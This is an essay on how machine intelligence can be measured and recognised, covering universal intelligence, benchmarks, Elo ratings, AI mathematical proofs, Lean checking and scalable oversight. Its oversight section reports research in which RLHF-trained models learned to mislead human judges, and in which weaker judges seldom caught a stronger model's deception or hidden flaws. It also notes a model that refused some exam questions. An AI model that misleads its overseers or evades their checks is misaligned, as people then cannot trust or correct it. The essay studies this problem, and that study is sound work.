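K(μ) measures the complexity of an environment μ as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can print a trillion zeros, but printing a long irregular string usually takes a program about as long as the string. The environment receives a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight.

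The formula needs weights because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. An intelligent person who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then gives 58.

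A specialised program gets a low score. Deep Blue would get a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A very simple learning program, which records the reward that followed each action and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would do. Because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

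Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, looks free of human bias. It includes no human tasks, requires no language and does not depend on how the agent works. It relies on the theory of computation, in which every general model of computing proposed so far can compute the same things. Legg and Hutter concluded that universal intelligence is "in no way anthropocentric".

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *Universal Intelligence* suggests estimating the score by testing an agent on randomly generated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) began to investigate whether the measure could become a practical test.

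### The choice of reference machine

A more serious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for making mazes needs only a short program for a maze. In place of a language, the theory uses a *reference machine*, a universal computer that runs the programs. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for many purposes, but it can matter a great deal in Legg and Hutter's formula, because each bit doubles or halves a weight.

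Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a game of predicting the next number in a sequence, and two agents with these expected rewards:

| Agent | Maze | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Predictor | 0.3 | 0.8 |

On the first reference machine, the maze takes a 10-bit program and the number game takes a 13-bit program. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the maze counts eight times as much. In units of 1/8,192, the navigator scores 8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 7.4 and the predictor scores 8 × 0.3 + 0.8 = 3.2.

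On the second machine, the maze takes 13 bits and the number game takes 10. The navigator now scores 0.9 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.5, and the predictor scores 0.3 + 8 × 0.8 = 6.7. The predictor now ranks as more intelligent than the navigator, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple, but they did not prove it. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large. They described an environment in which the agent's first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always as high as possible, and the other leads to "hell", where it is always zero. They proved that some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight.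 On that machine, any agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999 and any other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of their other abilities.

Someone could rig the measure in this way against any agent, including AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. They could also rig it in favour of any computer program, even one that does nothing. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

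This rigging requires only a small change in program length. The other environments keep a thousandth of their usual weight, as they would if each of their programs became about ten bits longer, which is less than two letters of ordinary text. Leike and Hutter considered requiring a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would then have to choose the standard. Markus Müller had earlier tried to identify the natural machines mathematically, but failed because the probability distribution he needed does not exist.

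An alternative to a single score is to call one agent more intelligent than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can beat another by this rule if every computable environment counts. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards one forever and punishes the other after their behaviour first differs. A brilliant scientist therefore does not outrank a program that does nothing, because some environment rewards doing nothing.

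Any useful comparison of intelligence therefore requires somebody to decide which environments matter. As with the frames of reference for agency, an alien who made the same choice would get the same result. But mathematics does not determine the choice, and people would probably prefer a machine on which familiar things had short programs. They can reduce the influence of that preference by checking whether a ranking stays the same on a different machine. The ranking of the navigator and the predictor changes, but on any machine that nobody had rigged, a person would probably outrank a program that always guesses one head.

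### One test for humans, animals and machines

Even if everyone agreed on the environments, they would still have to decide how to give the test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, asked whether one test could serve humans, animals, plants and machines. They separate the task, which must be the same for every subject, from the *interface*, which should suit the subject. A fair interface neither gives away information about the task nor hides any. For example, a computer could receive an exercise as a string of characters, and a person could receive the same information as a picture, because people would typically do much better with a picture than with the string.

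The wrong interface can hide an intelligence completely. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention Kate Allatt, a woman with locked-in syndrome. Those around her assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell words by blinking. Timing can also hide an ability. A chimpanzee called Ayumu can note the positions of nine numerals shown for only 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to remember the position of one in that time. A plant would need a far slower test than a person or a chimpanzee.

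Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose a test that keeps changing the task, the timing and the level of detail in response to the subject's results. The score comes from the conditions in which the subject did best, because averaging over all the conditions would penalise the subject for every unsuitable interface the tester tried. A tester can never try every interface, so even the best result is likely to be an underestimate. A very long search risks an overestimate, because it may train the subject and make it more intelligent than it was at the start.

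The difficulty depends on how much the tester knows. In the easiest case she knows which agent she is testing, what it finds rewarding, how to communicate with it and what timing suits it. In the hardest she knows none of this and has not even noticed the agent. Not knowing the rewards is a particular problem for Legg and Hutter's approach, since an alien that did not care about the reward would look as stupid as one that could not work out how to get it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo think a test that works for every possible agent in the physical world, in a reasonable time, is "just a theoretical idea". They are more hopeful about simple virtual worlds.

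An early prototype test shows how hard it is to avoid using humans as the standard. Researchers gave the same exercises to humans and to a fairly simple learning program, and the humans did not clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo took this as a sign that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. Their conclusion is sensible, but it assumes that humans should score higher on a test that was supposed to have no human standard.

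The need to check intelligence tests against human judgment may not be permanent. Early thermometers had to agree roughly with the sense of touch before anyone would trust them to correct it. Physicists later found a theory of heat that defines temperature without reference to how anything feels. We have no comparable theory of intelligence, so anyone who builds a universal test still has to check it against cases people already feel sure about.

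### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that intelligence is a single quantity like temperature. They ask us to imagine a complete, weighted list of cognitive tasks that gives some machine an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that another, about equally plausible list will always give a very different figure. This is the problem of the reference machine again, though they reach it without mathematics.

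The weights would matter less if different abilities rose and fell together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that this may be partly true of people, whose scores on IQ puzzles perhaps correlate with a wider set of abilities. But a correlation found in one species need not hold in anything else. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the example of a small program that Pritika Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003, which did fairly well on many IQ tests. It would be absurd to conclude that the program also had the other abilities of a person with the same score.

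Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles human intelligence, and "strange" to the extent that it does not. The resemblance can be in what a system does or in how it does it. They expect AI to remain strange, superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, sometimes with brilliant insights and bizarre mistakes in the same subject.

If so, an obvious mistake does not prove that a system lacks high general ability. Their main example is programs that label images. Someone can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program labels it as something else. Some critics concluded that such programs had never learned what the objects were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2019, after experiments indicated that the programs were responding consistently to features people cannot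 see. Optical illusions also lead people to make predictable mistakes, and nobody takes these as proof that humans are unintelligent.

Likewise, a high score on an IQ test, or on any other single kind of task, does not show that a machine has the wide range of abilities that a person with that score would have.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about what a single result can prove, but a mistake is still evidence about the task on which it occurs. A hospital should not rely on a program that a few altered pixels can fool, however intelligent it may be in general. Some comparisons are also possible without a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. It hardly matters that no choice of weights is uniquely correct when nearly every reasonable choice gives the same answer.

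### Uneven scores

Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 includes two results that illustrate the uneven abilities of current AI. The model scored 74.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions in many academic subjects. Specialists wrote the questions with definite answers so that marking is straightforward. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the percentage of projects in which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's.

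The difference between 74.2 and 41.3 does not itself measure how uneven the model is, because the two percentages count different things and one test might be easier than the other. Comparing the model with people is more informative. Hardly anyone could answer three-quarters of the exam's questions, which range far beyond any one person's education, while human professionals completed all the projects. No single professional could have done them all, because they come from different trades. But a graphic designer can usually do her own job, and she would probably get nearly all of the exam questions wrong. The model does far better than she could on the exam, yet it produces acceptable work on fewer than half of the projects.

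A score can also reflect what a model refuses to do. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes tests of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which refused to answer 9 per cent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. It still scored 53 per cent, the highest recorded at the time. Its ranking fell significantly in tests that counted refusals as failures. A refusal is a drawback for someone who wants an answer, but it is not evidence that the model could not have given one.

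### Whether calling a model "alien" explains anything

If we should expect a strange intelligence to fail in bizarre ways, it may seem that no failure could count against it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) object to the popular description of language models as a new "alien" intelligence, calling it "an almost complete dodge". They say that people who use the phrase assume that the models' behaviour is obviously intelligent and that the process behind it is unlike human thought, without offering a scientific way to assess either claim.

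There are good reasons to distrust behaviour as evidence of machine intelligence. A test and its answers may have been in a model's training data. GPT-4 did much worse than its reported score on programming problems that were not in its training data. A test may also measure different things in different subjects. An earlier model, GPT-3, did about as well as nine-year-old children on puzzles about false beliefs. Such a puzzle can ask where someone will look for an object that was moved without her knowledge, and the correct answer is where she left it. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the puzzles slightly, so that they still required the same kind of reasoning, language models did significantly worse. Psychologists have other evidence about how children understand what people believe, so they can learn more from a child's correct answer than from a model's.

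Linguists often attribute a speaker's mistakes to limits of memory or attention and say that the underlying knowledge is intact. Millière and Buckner warn that such explanations need independent evidence, because otherwise people can use them to protect a theory from any awkward result. They do not say that the word "alien" can excuse any failure, but someone could use it in a similar way to protect the claim that a model is intelligent, by counting every success as intelligence and every failure as strangeness.

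Millière and Buckner also accept that some mistakes do not show that a model lacks an ability, so they largely agree with Chilson and Schwitzgebel about what test scores can prove. The two pairs disagree about what intelligence is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it by what a system can achieve by using information, while Millière and Buckner, like Block, think the process behind the behaviour also matters.

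Explaining a model's mistake by its strangeness is acceptable if the explanation predicts further failures. Suppose a model miscounts the letters in a word, and an engineer suggests this is because the model receives text in chunks several letters long. The model should then also have trouble spelling words backwards, and should do better if someone puts spaces between the letters. If neither happens, the engineer was wrong. Saying only that the model has an alien mind predicts neither result, so it cannot explain the mistake.

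### Looking inside for concepts that humans lack

Millière and Buckner say that people should not call language models "alien" until somebody has explained the term and how to study the differences inside the models. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues try to do this in *Xeno-Interpretability* (September 2026). They point out that a machine could have alien abilities, alien goals, or ideas that people were unlikely to think of, and that people might still understand all of these. They are interested in the stronger possibility that a language model uses "xeno-representations", distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept.

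Their proposal depends on separating two achievements. Researchers *identify* a pattern of activity inside a model when they can find it reliably and change it with predictable results. They *interpret* the pattern when they can say what it means in human terms. The first might be possible without the second. A pattern would be a candidate if it met three conditions:

1. Researchers can find the same pattern again in a specified range of situations.
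2. Changing the pattern has a specific and repeatable effect on what the model computes or does.
3. Attempts to describe its meaning fail, or keep giving different answers, while the pattern itself remains stable.

The second condition matters because information can be present without being used. In an example from Millière and Buckner, someone throws block letters into a pond, and an observer with a good enough instrument works out the word from the ripples. This would not show that the pond understood the word. But if changing a pattern inside a model reliably changes its answers, the model must be using the pattern in some way.

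Pierucci and colleagues' examples of xeno-representations are all hypothetical. One is a pattern that becomes active for a deceptive promise, an unexpected cadence in music, an exception to a legal rule and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person might say that these all involve a broken expectation, but the model might be grouping them by a more exact relation that "broken expectation" describes only roughly.

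Pierucci and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. A distinction divides a model's internal states into two sets. If there are N possible states, there are 2^N ways to choose the states on one side, and most of these choices have no description much shorter than a list of the states. If there were infinitely many states, some distinctions would have no finite description. The argument is correct, but it applies to any language, including an alien one, so it does not show a limit specific to humans. Nearly all of these distinctions are also arbitrary. As they accept, only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any distinctions that people cannot understand.

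They make a stronger point, that finding familiar concepts inside models is weak evidence that models contain nothing unfamiliar, because of how researchers search. To find out whether a model represents deception, researchers usually collect examples that people have labelled as deceptive and look for a pattern that goes with them. This method can find human concepts but is poor at finding anything else.

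Starting with patterns instead of labels would remove some of this bias. Researchers would still have to decide which activity to record, which effects to measure and how similar two patterns must be to count as the same. The explorer's choice to measure the resistance of the alien threads was also a human decision, but the current flowed through them regardless of who was measuring.

The third condition is harder to define without human concepts, because it is about what people have failed to describe. A hundred failed attempts to interpret a pattern might mean that no human concept fits it, or that nobody has yet thought of the right one. Nobody had the concept of entropy before the nineteenth century, and students now learn it in a few weeks. If researchers studied a xeno-representation for long enough to predict when it would appear and what it would do, they might well form a new human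 concept. The term "xeno-representation" would then describe the state of human knowledge more than a permanent feature of the machine.

Finding such a pattern would not show how intelligent the machine was either, because a weak model could use distinctions that nobody understands and a brilliant one could get all its results with familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues say that their claim is not about a model's level of intelligence. Looking inside a machine may show how strange it is, but an observer still has to test it on tasks to find out what it can do.

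### What a human-centred test can show

Every test involves a choice of tasks, so a test is not worthless just because people chose human tasks for it. How much it shows depends on whether those tasks are what the tester wants to know about. A client who needs an animation can use the Remote Labor Index without any theory of how machines think, because making an acceptable animation is exactly the ability she cares about. Hardly anyone needs to know which shape comes next in a row, so the answer to an IQ puzzle is useful only if it indicates other abilities. Psychologists have studied that connection in people, but researchers would have to establish it separately for each new kind of machine.

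Humanity's Last Exam falls between these cases. A high score shows that a model can answer hard questions with definite answers, which is useful in itself. It does not show that the model can do everything else the specialists who wrote the questions can do, such as choosing a good research problem or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. Testers can find out by setting those tasks too, and they will learn more if the tasks are new and very different from one another.

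Low scores are harder to interpret, as they were for the peas in the maze. An alien might fail the whole exam only because it had never needed chemistry. But if it arrived knowing nothing of human books, learned to read them and got three-quarters of the questions right a month later, its score would be much stronger evidence of general intelligence than the same score from a language model, because the model was trained on centuries of human writing.

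## Recognising an intelligence greater than one's own

If an alien answered every exam question correctly, its examiners would learn only that they needed a harder exam, which they might be unable to write. Games avoid this problem. A beginner who cannot write a chess puzzle hard enough to challenge a grandmaster can still play against him, or watch him play another grandmaster, and count the wins.

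### Counting wins

The physicist Arpad Elo turned such counts into a scale, which chess players still use. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has the rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so two equal players each expect to score 0.5. A player with a 400-point rating lead expects 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and one with an 800-point lead expects 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

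The ratings come entirely from results. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the expected one. If one game can change a rating by at most 20 points, a player with an expected score of 0.91 gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat. Whoever keeps the ratings needs to know the rules well enough to tell who has won, but does not need to understand any of the moves.

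A judge who always loses cannot use her own games to rank the players who beat her. Suppose she is rated 1,000 and plays a hundred games against each of two experts, one rated 2,200 and the other 2,800. Her expected score per game is about 0.001 against the first and 0.00003 against the second, so she will probably lose all two hundred games, and those results won't show which expert is stronger. If the experts play each other, the stronger one should score about 0.97 per game, and ten games will probably be enough to identify that player. The judge could also take a head start, as weaker Go players do by placing extra stones on the board, but this works only because she then stops losing every game.

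Elo's formula assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale, so that anyone who beats a strong player is stronger still. In work first published in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to play against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games by luring KataGo into blunders, yet human amateurs could easily beat it. No set of ratings can fit all these results, and a judge who saw only the games against KataGo would have thought the new program was the best Go player in the world. A winning record is therefore much better evidence of general skill at a game if it includes many different opponents.

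### Predicting success without predicting moves

Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2008 posts that a weaker chess player can predict a stronger player's success without being able to predict the moves. If a novice could always tell where a grandmaster would move next, she could play as well as he does by making the same moves. She can't play that well, so she must fail to predict some of his moves, but she can still be almost certain that he will beat her.

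She can be so sure of the result while unsure of every step towards it because she believes the grandmaster will choose whichever move helps him win. Her list of likely moves leaves this belief out, as replacing him with a die would show. Suppose she thinks five moves are equally likely in some position. If a die chose among those five, her forecast of the next move would be no less accurate. But if the die went on choosing from her lists for the rest of the game, she would no longer expect that side to win.

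To make this prediction, she needs to know what he is trying to achieve and have a reason to think he is good at it, usually a record of earlier wins. Being unable to follow his moves is not enough, because the moves of a small child or a random number generator are also hard to predict.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a famously surprising move during a five-game Go match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more of it than their opponent. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals generally avoided such a move so early in the game because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side.

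The experts watching AlphaGo play Lee Sedol did not recognise its brilliant move. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, could not say whether it was good or bad, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous October, said "It's not a human move", and came to think it beautiful. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo estimated that a human player would have chosen it about one time in 10,000.

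AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. Lee later said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that merely calculated probabilities, until this move persuaded him it was creative.

The fourth game shows why the result mattered so much. Lee found a brilliant move of his own, the 78th, and AlphaGo's replies soon began to look strange. This time the strange moves were bad, and Lee won. Someone who judged moves only by how odd they looked could not have told AlphaGo's best move from its worst.

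One win does not prove that move 37 was good, since AlphaGo made about a hundred other moves in the same game. Players have since had time to study the style AlphaGo introduced. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Players made better decisions and played more new moves after programs surpassed humans. The researchers scored the moves with a Go program, so they relied on one superior program to assess what people had learned from others. They had good reason to trust it, because such programs beat every human.

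### Proofs that no human had found

An outcome check is a way to test a result without being able to produce it. Mathematics allows a more informative outcome check than a count of wins. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but it is easy to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, someone who could never have found a proof may be able to check each of its steps.

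AI systems produced many proofs of this kind in late 2026. One concerns a puzzle about switches called 3-SAT, which Xu Yue (2026) explains for readers of a Chinese science newspaper in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. There is a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule lists three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its listed position. The problem is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about a thousand settings, and each extra switch doubles the number.

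In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method can avoid this kind of growth. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some constant c greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps to solve the hardest puzzles with n switches. A better method might slow the growth, but it would still be exponential. Many other results about which problems are hard depend on this assumption.

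On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that the hypothesis is false. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a much smaller factor, the new method takes

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where O stands for multiplication by some constant. The exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows, so for large enough puzzles the method is faster than 2^(cn), however small c is.

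Anthropic published its own refutation at the same time. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", and that researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The model produced 14 million tokens, the chunks of text that language models output, or roughly ten million words. If one complete attempt took 50,000 tokens, the model could have made only 280 attempts, far too few for a blind search to come across a proof, so it must have had a good idea of where to look.

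Nobody could have recognised this achievement by running the algorithm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 switches and rules, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The method therefore has no advantage on any puzzle a computer could hold. An observer who looked only for practical effects would have missed one of the year's most important results in computer science.

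The other proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed. The conjecture concerns problems for which finding the best answer takes too long, so people accept one that is nearly as good. One example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research* that, if the conjecture is true, no fast method for Max-Cut and dozens of other problems can guarantee an answer closer to the best than certain existing methods do, unless P equals NP. When Khot won a major prize for this work, there was no firm consensus on whether the conjecture was true.

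OpenAI's proof was one of 372 results it released on 6 October 2026. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read it that night. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent Aaronson. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code is a way of writing information with a great deal of redundancy, and the test checks a small part of it for errors. Moshkovitz compared the code with two that specialists already knew, and said it was neither of them but "some alien craziness". She also thought a proof using a more natural code might still exist.

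Her remark is valuable evidence because she had spent her career on the problem and knew what people had tried. She did not recognise the construction, which makes it less likely that the model had copied its proof from some neglected paper. The field was also active. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

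Moshkovitz could also see that the proof was both strange and successful, while the experts watching move 37 could not see both until the game was over. People could recognise the 372 results as achievements because they understood the questions, although humans appear to have understood almost none of the proofs when Aaronson wrote about them the next day. This counts against the claim, made by the sceptic in the argument about the tree, that people recognise only the achievements they understand.

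In October, OpenAI's model found a way to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers in about n^2.25 steps. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch recalls that he then expected either a further improvement or a pause long enough to make him suspect that 2.25 was the best possible. It never occurred to him that anyone would prove it was, which OpenAI's AI did in November. Like the novice facing the grandmaster, he had good reason to expect more successes but could not tell what form they would take.

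People can sometimes even rank two results that they could not have produced. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a grid of other numbers. It implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the two proofs. Anthropic's shows that at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations are needed, and OpenAI's shows that at least exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)) are, where Ω stands for multiplication by some positive constant. Because 4/3 is greater than 5/4, Anthropic's result is stronger. This does not show that Anthropic's model is more intelligent, since one result is a very small sample.

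### What Lean verifies

Many of these proofs are too big for humans to digest, as The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) points out. Mathematicians therefore use a proof checker called Lean. A person or machine writes the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's formal language. A fairly small program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a proof cannot pass because it is persuasive or because its author is famous.

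Lean requires details that people leave out on paper. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow revisits a short proof he had explained the year before. One step fails for very short inputs, which a human reader would ignore but Lean requires to be handled separately. Another step was so obviously true that he hadn't mentioned it, but it is very complicated to express in Lean.

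The check covers only the statement written in Lean, not whether it means the same as the English sentence it is supposed to express. The Xena project, a blog about Lean and mathematics, looked at 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with Lean code, and reports that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). In one case the paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the main theorem.

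Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's paper, that AI models made this comparison for Anthropic's refutation. Szeider examined the statement that OpenAI had verified and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. A person can make the comparison even when the proof is far beyond them, because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof and may take up only a few pages.

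### What human understanding added

A person can check every step of a proof and still not understand it. As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a difficult manuscript until he felt he had checked all of it. His adviser then asked him for the intuition behind the proof. "I had nothing", Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

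Mathematicians were in much the same position with the AI proofs. Xu quotes Impagliazzo as saying that the first version OpenAI sent was completely unreadable, and reports that his group produced a clearer one before the release. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon published simpler proofs, which gave up some of the method's speed to make the main idea clearer. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to try to understand them.

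This work helps in judging the intelligence behind the machine-checked theorems, although it was not needed to establish that they are true. A correct proof may work through a million dull cases, or it may contain an idea that makes the problem easy. Lean accepts both, but a person who understands the proof can tell which kind it is, whether the idea is new, and whether it might solve other problems.

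### Where there is no such check

The machines proved only statements that mathematicians had already written down, often decades earlier, and that everyone in the field agreed were important. The proofs are equally difficult whoever chose the problems, but proving the Unique Games Conjecture is not evidence that a machine could have thought of it. A machine might be much better or worse at finding good questions than at answering them.

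The machines also failed far more often than they succeeded. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given, which implies more than 3,700 attempts for its 372 successes. The record is still extraordinary, because people had failed to solve these problems.

A superintelligence would have to surpass people in virtually all domains, so even a perfect record in mathematics would not be enough to make a machine one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warned that a machine's abilities may be very uneven.

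The sceptic should not use these limits to dismiss what AI has done. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even cautious computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic about AI would be when it started solving major mathematical problems, such as the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. He objects to people who now say they never doubted AI would do this and name some new feat that would impress them. People can avoid this by deciding in advance what each result would show. A proof of a famous conjecture shows exceptional mathematical ability, even after people get used to it.

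Judgements of policy, strategy and taste are much harder to check. Suppose a machine advises a city to close its centre to cars, and five years later there are fewer accidents. The number might have fallen anyway, and nobody can run the five years again with the roads open. If forty cities agreed to try the plan and a lottery chose twenty to start first, comparing the two groups would be far more informative. But it would take years, and residents might still disagree about whether fewer accidents were worth longer journeys.

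A military or business strategy has a clearer aim than a matter of taste, but there may be only one war or takeover to judge it by, and a bad plan can succeed through luck or greater resources. With taste, there may be no agreed result. If a machine preferred novels that every critic found dull, their verdict wouldn't show whether its taste was worse than theirs or better. Experts also disagreed about move 37, but the rules of Go determine who wins.

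### Weaker judges of stronger models

When people cannot check outcomes, they may have to judge a stronger machine by its arguments. AI researchers study this by asking a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, to decide whether a stronger model's answers are right. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can score the judge.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), humans and weaker models judged answers to questions about stories they were not allowed to read. Two copies of a stronger model, which could read the story, argued for different answers and quoted from the text, and a program confirmed which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent without help, and the weaker models improved from 48 to 76 per cent. The judges did not need to be as capable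 as the debaters, because each debater had a reason to expose the other's mistakes, much as a novice can compare two chess experts by having them play each other.

In that experiment the debaters' main advantage was that they could read the story. A superior mind would also reason better about facts that everyone can see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of advantage in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate helped the judges when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. When the judges had the same information but were less capable, the results were mixed, and in some tasks they did no better with a debate than by answering the question themselves.

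Without an opponent to correct it, a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models by rewarding answers people were likely to approve of, then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by about 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for computer programs.

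Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings to estimate how such judgements depend on the difference in strength. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, models played games in which one tried to deceive and another tried to catch it. The table gives estimates for a judge rated 400 points below the model it is judging, allowing for help from a chain of models in between, each checking one slightly stronger than itself.

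| Game | Judge's estimated success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a liar | 13.5 |
| Finding a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0 |
| War game | 9.4 |

Under Elo's formula, a player 400 points behind has an expected score of about 9 per cent. The judges did hardly better than that in the war game and the search for hidden flaws, but much better in debate. Success rates fell further as the difference in strength increased.

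All these experiments used now outdated models, and the exact figures would be different today. They also measured whether a judge could tell that a particular answer was right, which is harder than telling that a model is stronger. A judge who misses nine hidden flaws out of ten will realise that the model is better at this than she is as soon as someone shows her the flaws. The researchers could do that because they knew the answers, but nobody could do it for a question that no human can answer.

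### Rice's theorem

Some critics think mathematics prevents people from recognising a superintelligence. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They relied on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

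The proof uses Turing's discovery that no procedure can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. For example, the property could be "plays excellent chess".

1. Suppose there were a perfect checker that could examine any program and decide whether it plays excellent chess.
2. Take any program P, and write a new program that first runs P, ignores whatever P prints, and then plays chess like a grandmaster.
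3. If P stops, the new program goes on to play excellent chess. If P runs forever, the new program never makes a move.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every P, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

Replacing chess with superintelligence gives Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion, provided that superintelligence depends only on what a program computes. Block would dispute that condition, since he thought that how a program computes also mattered. Even if the condition holds, the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every possible program, so people may still judge a particular program correctly. For example, if P prints "hello" and stops, anyone can see that the new program will go on to play chess.

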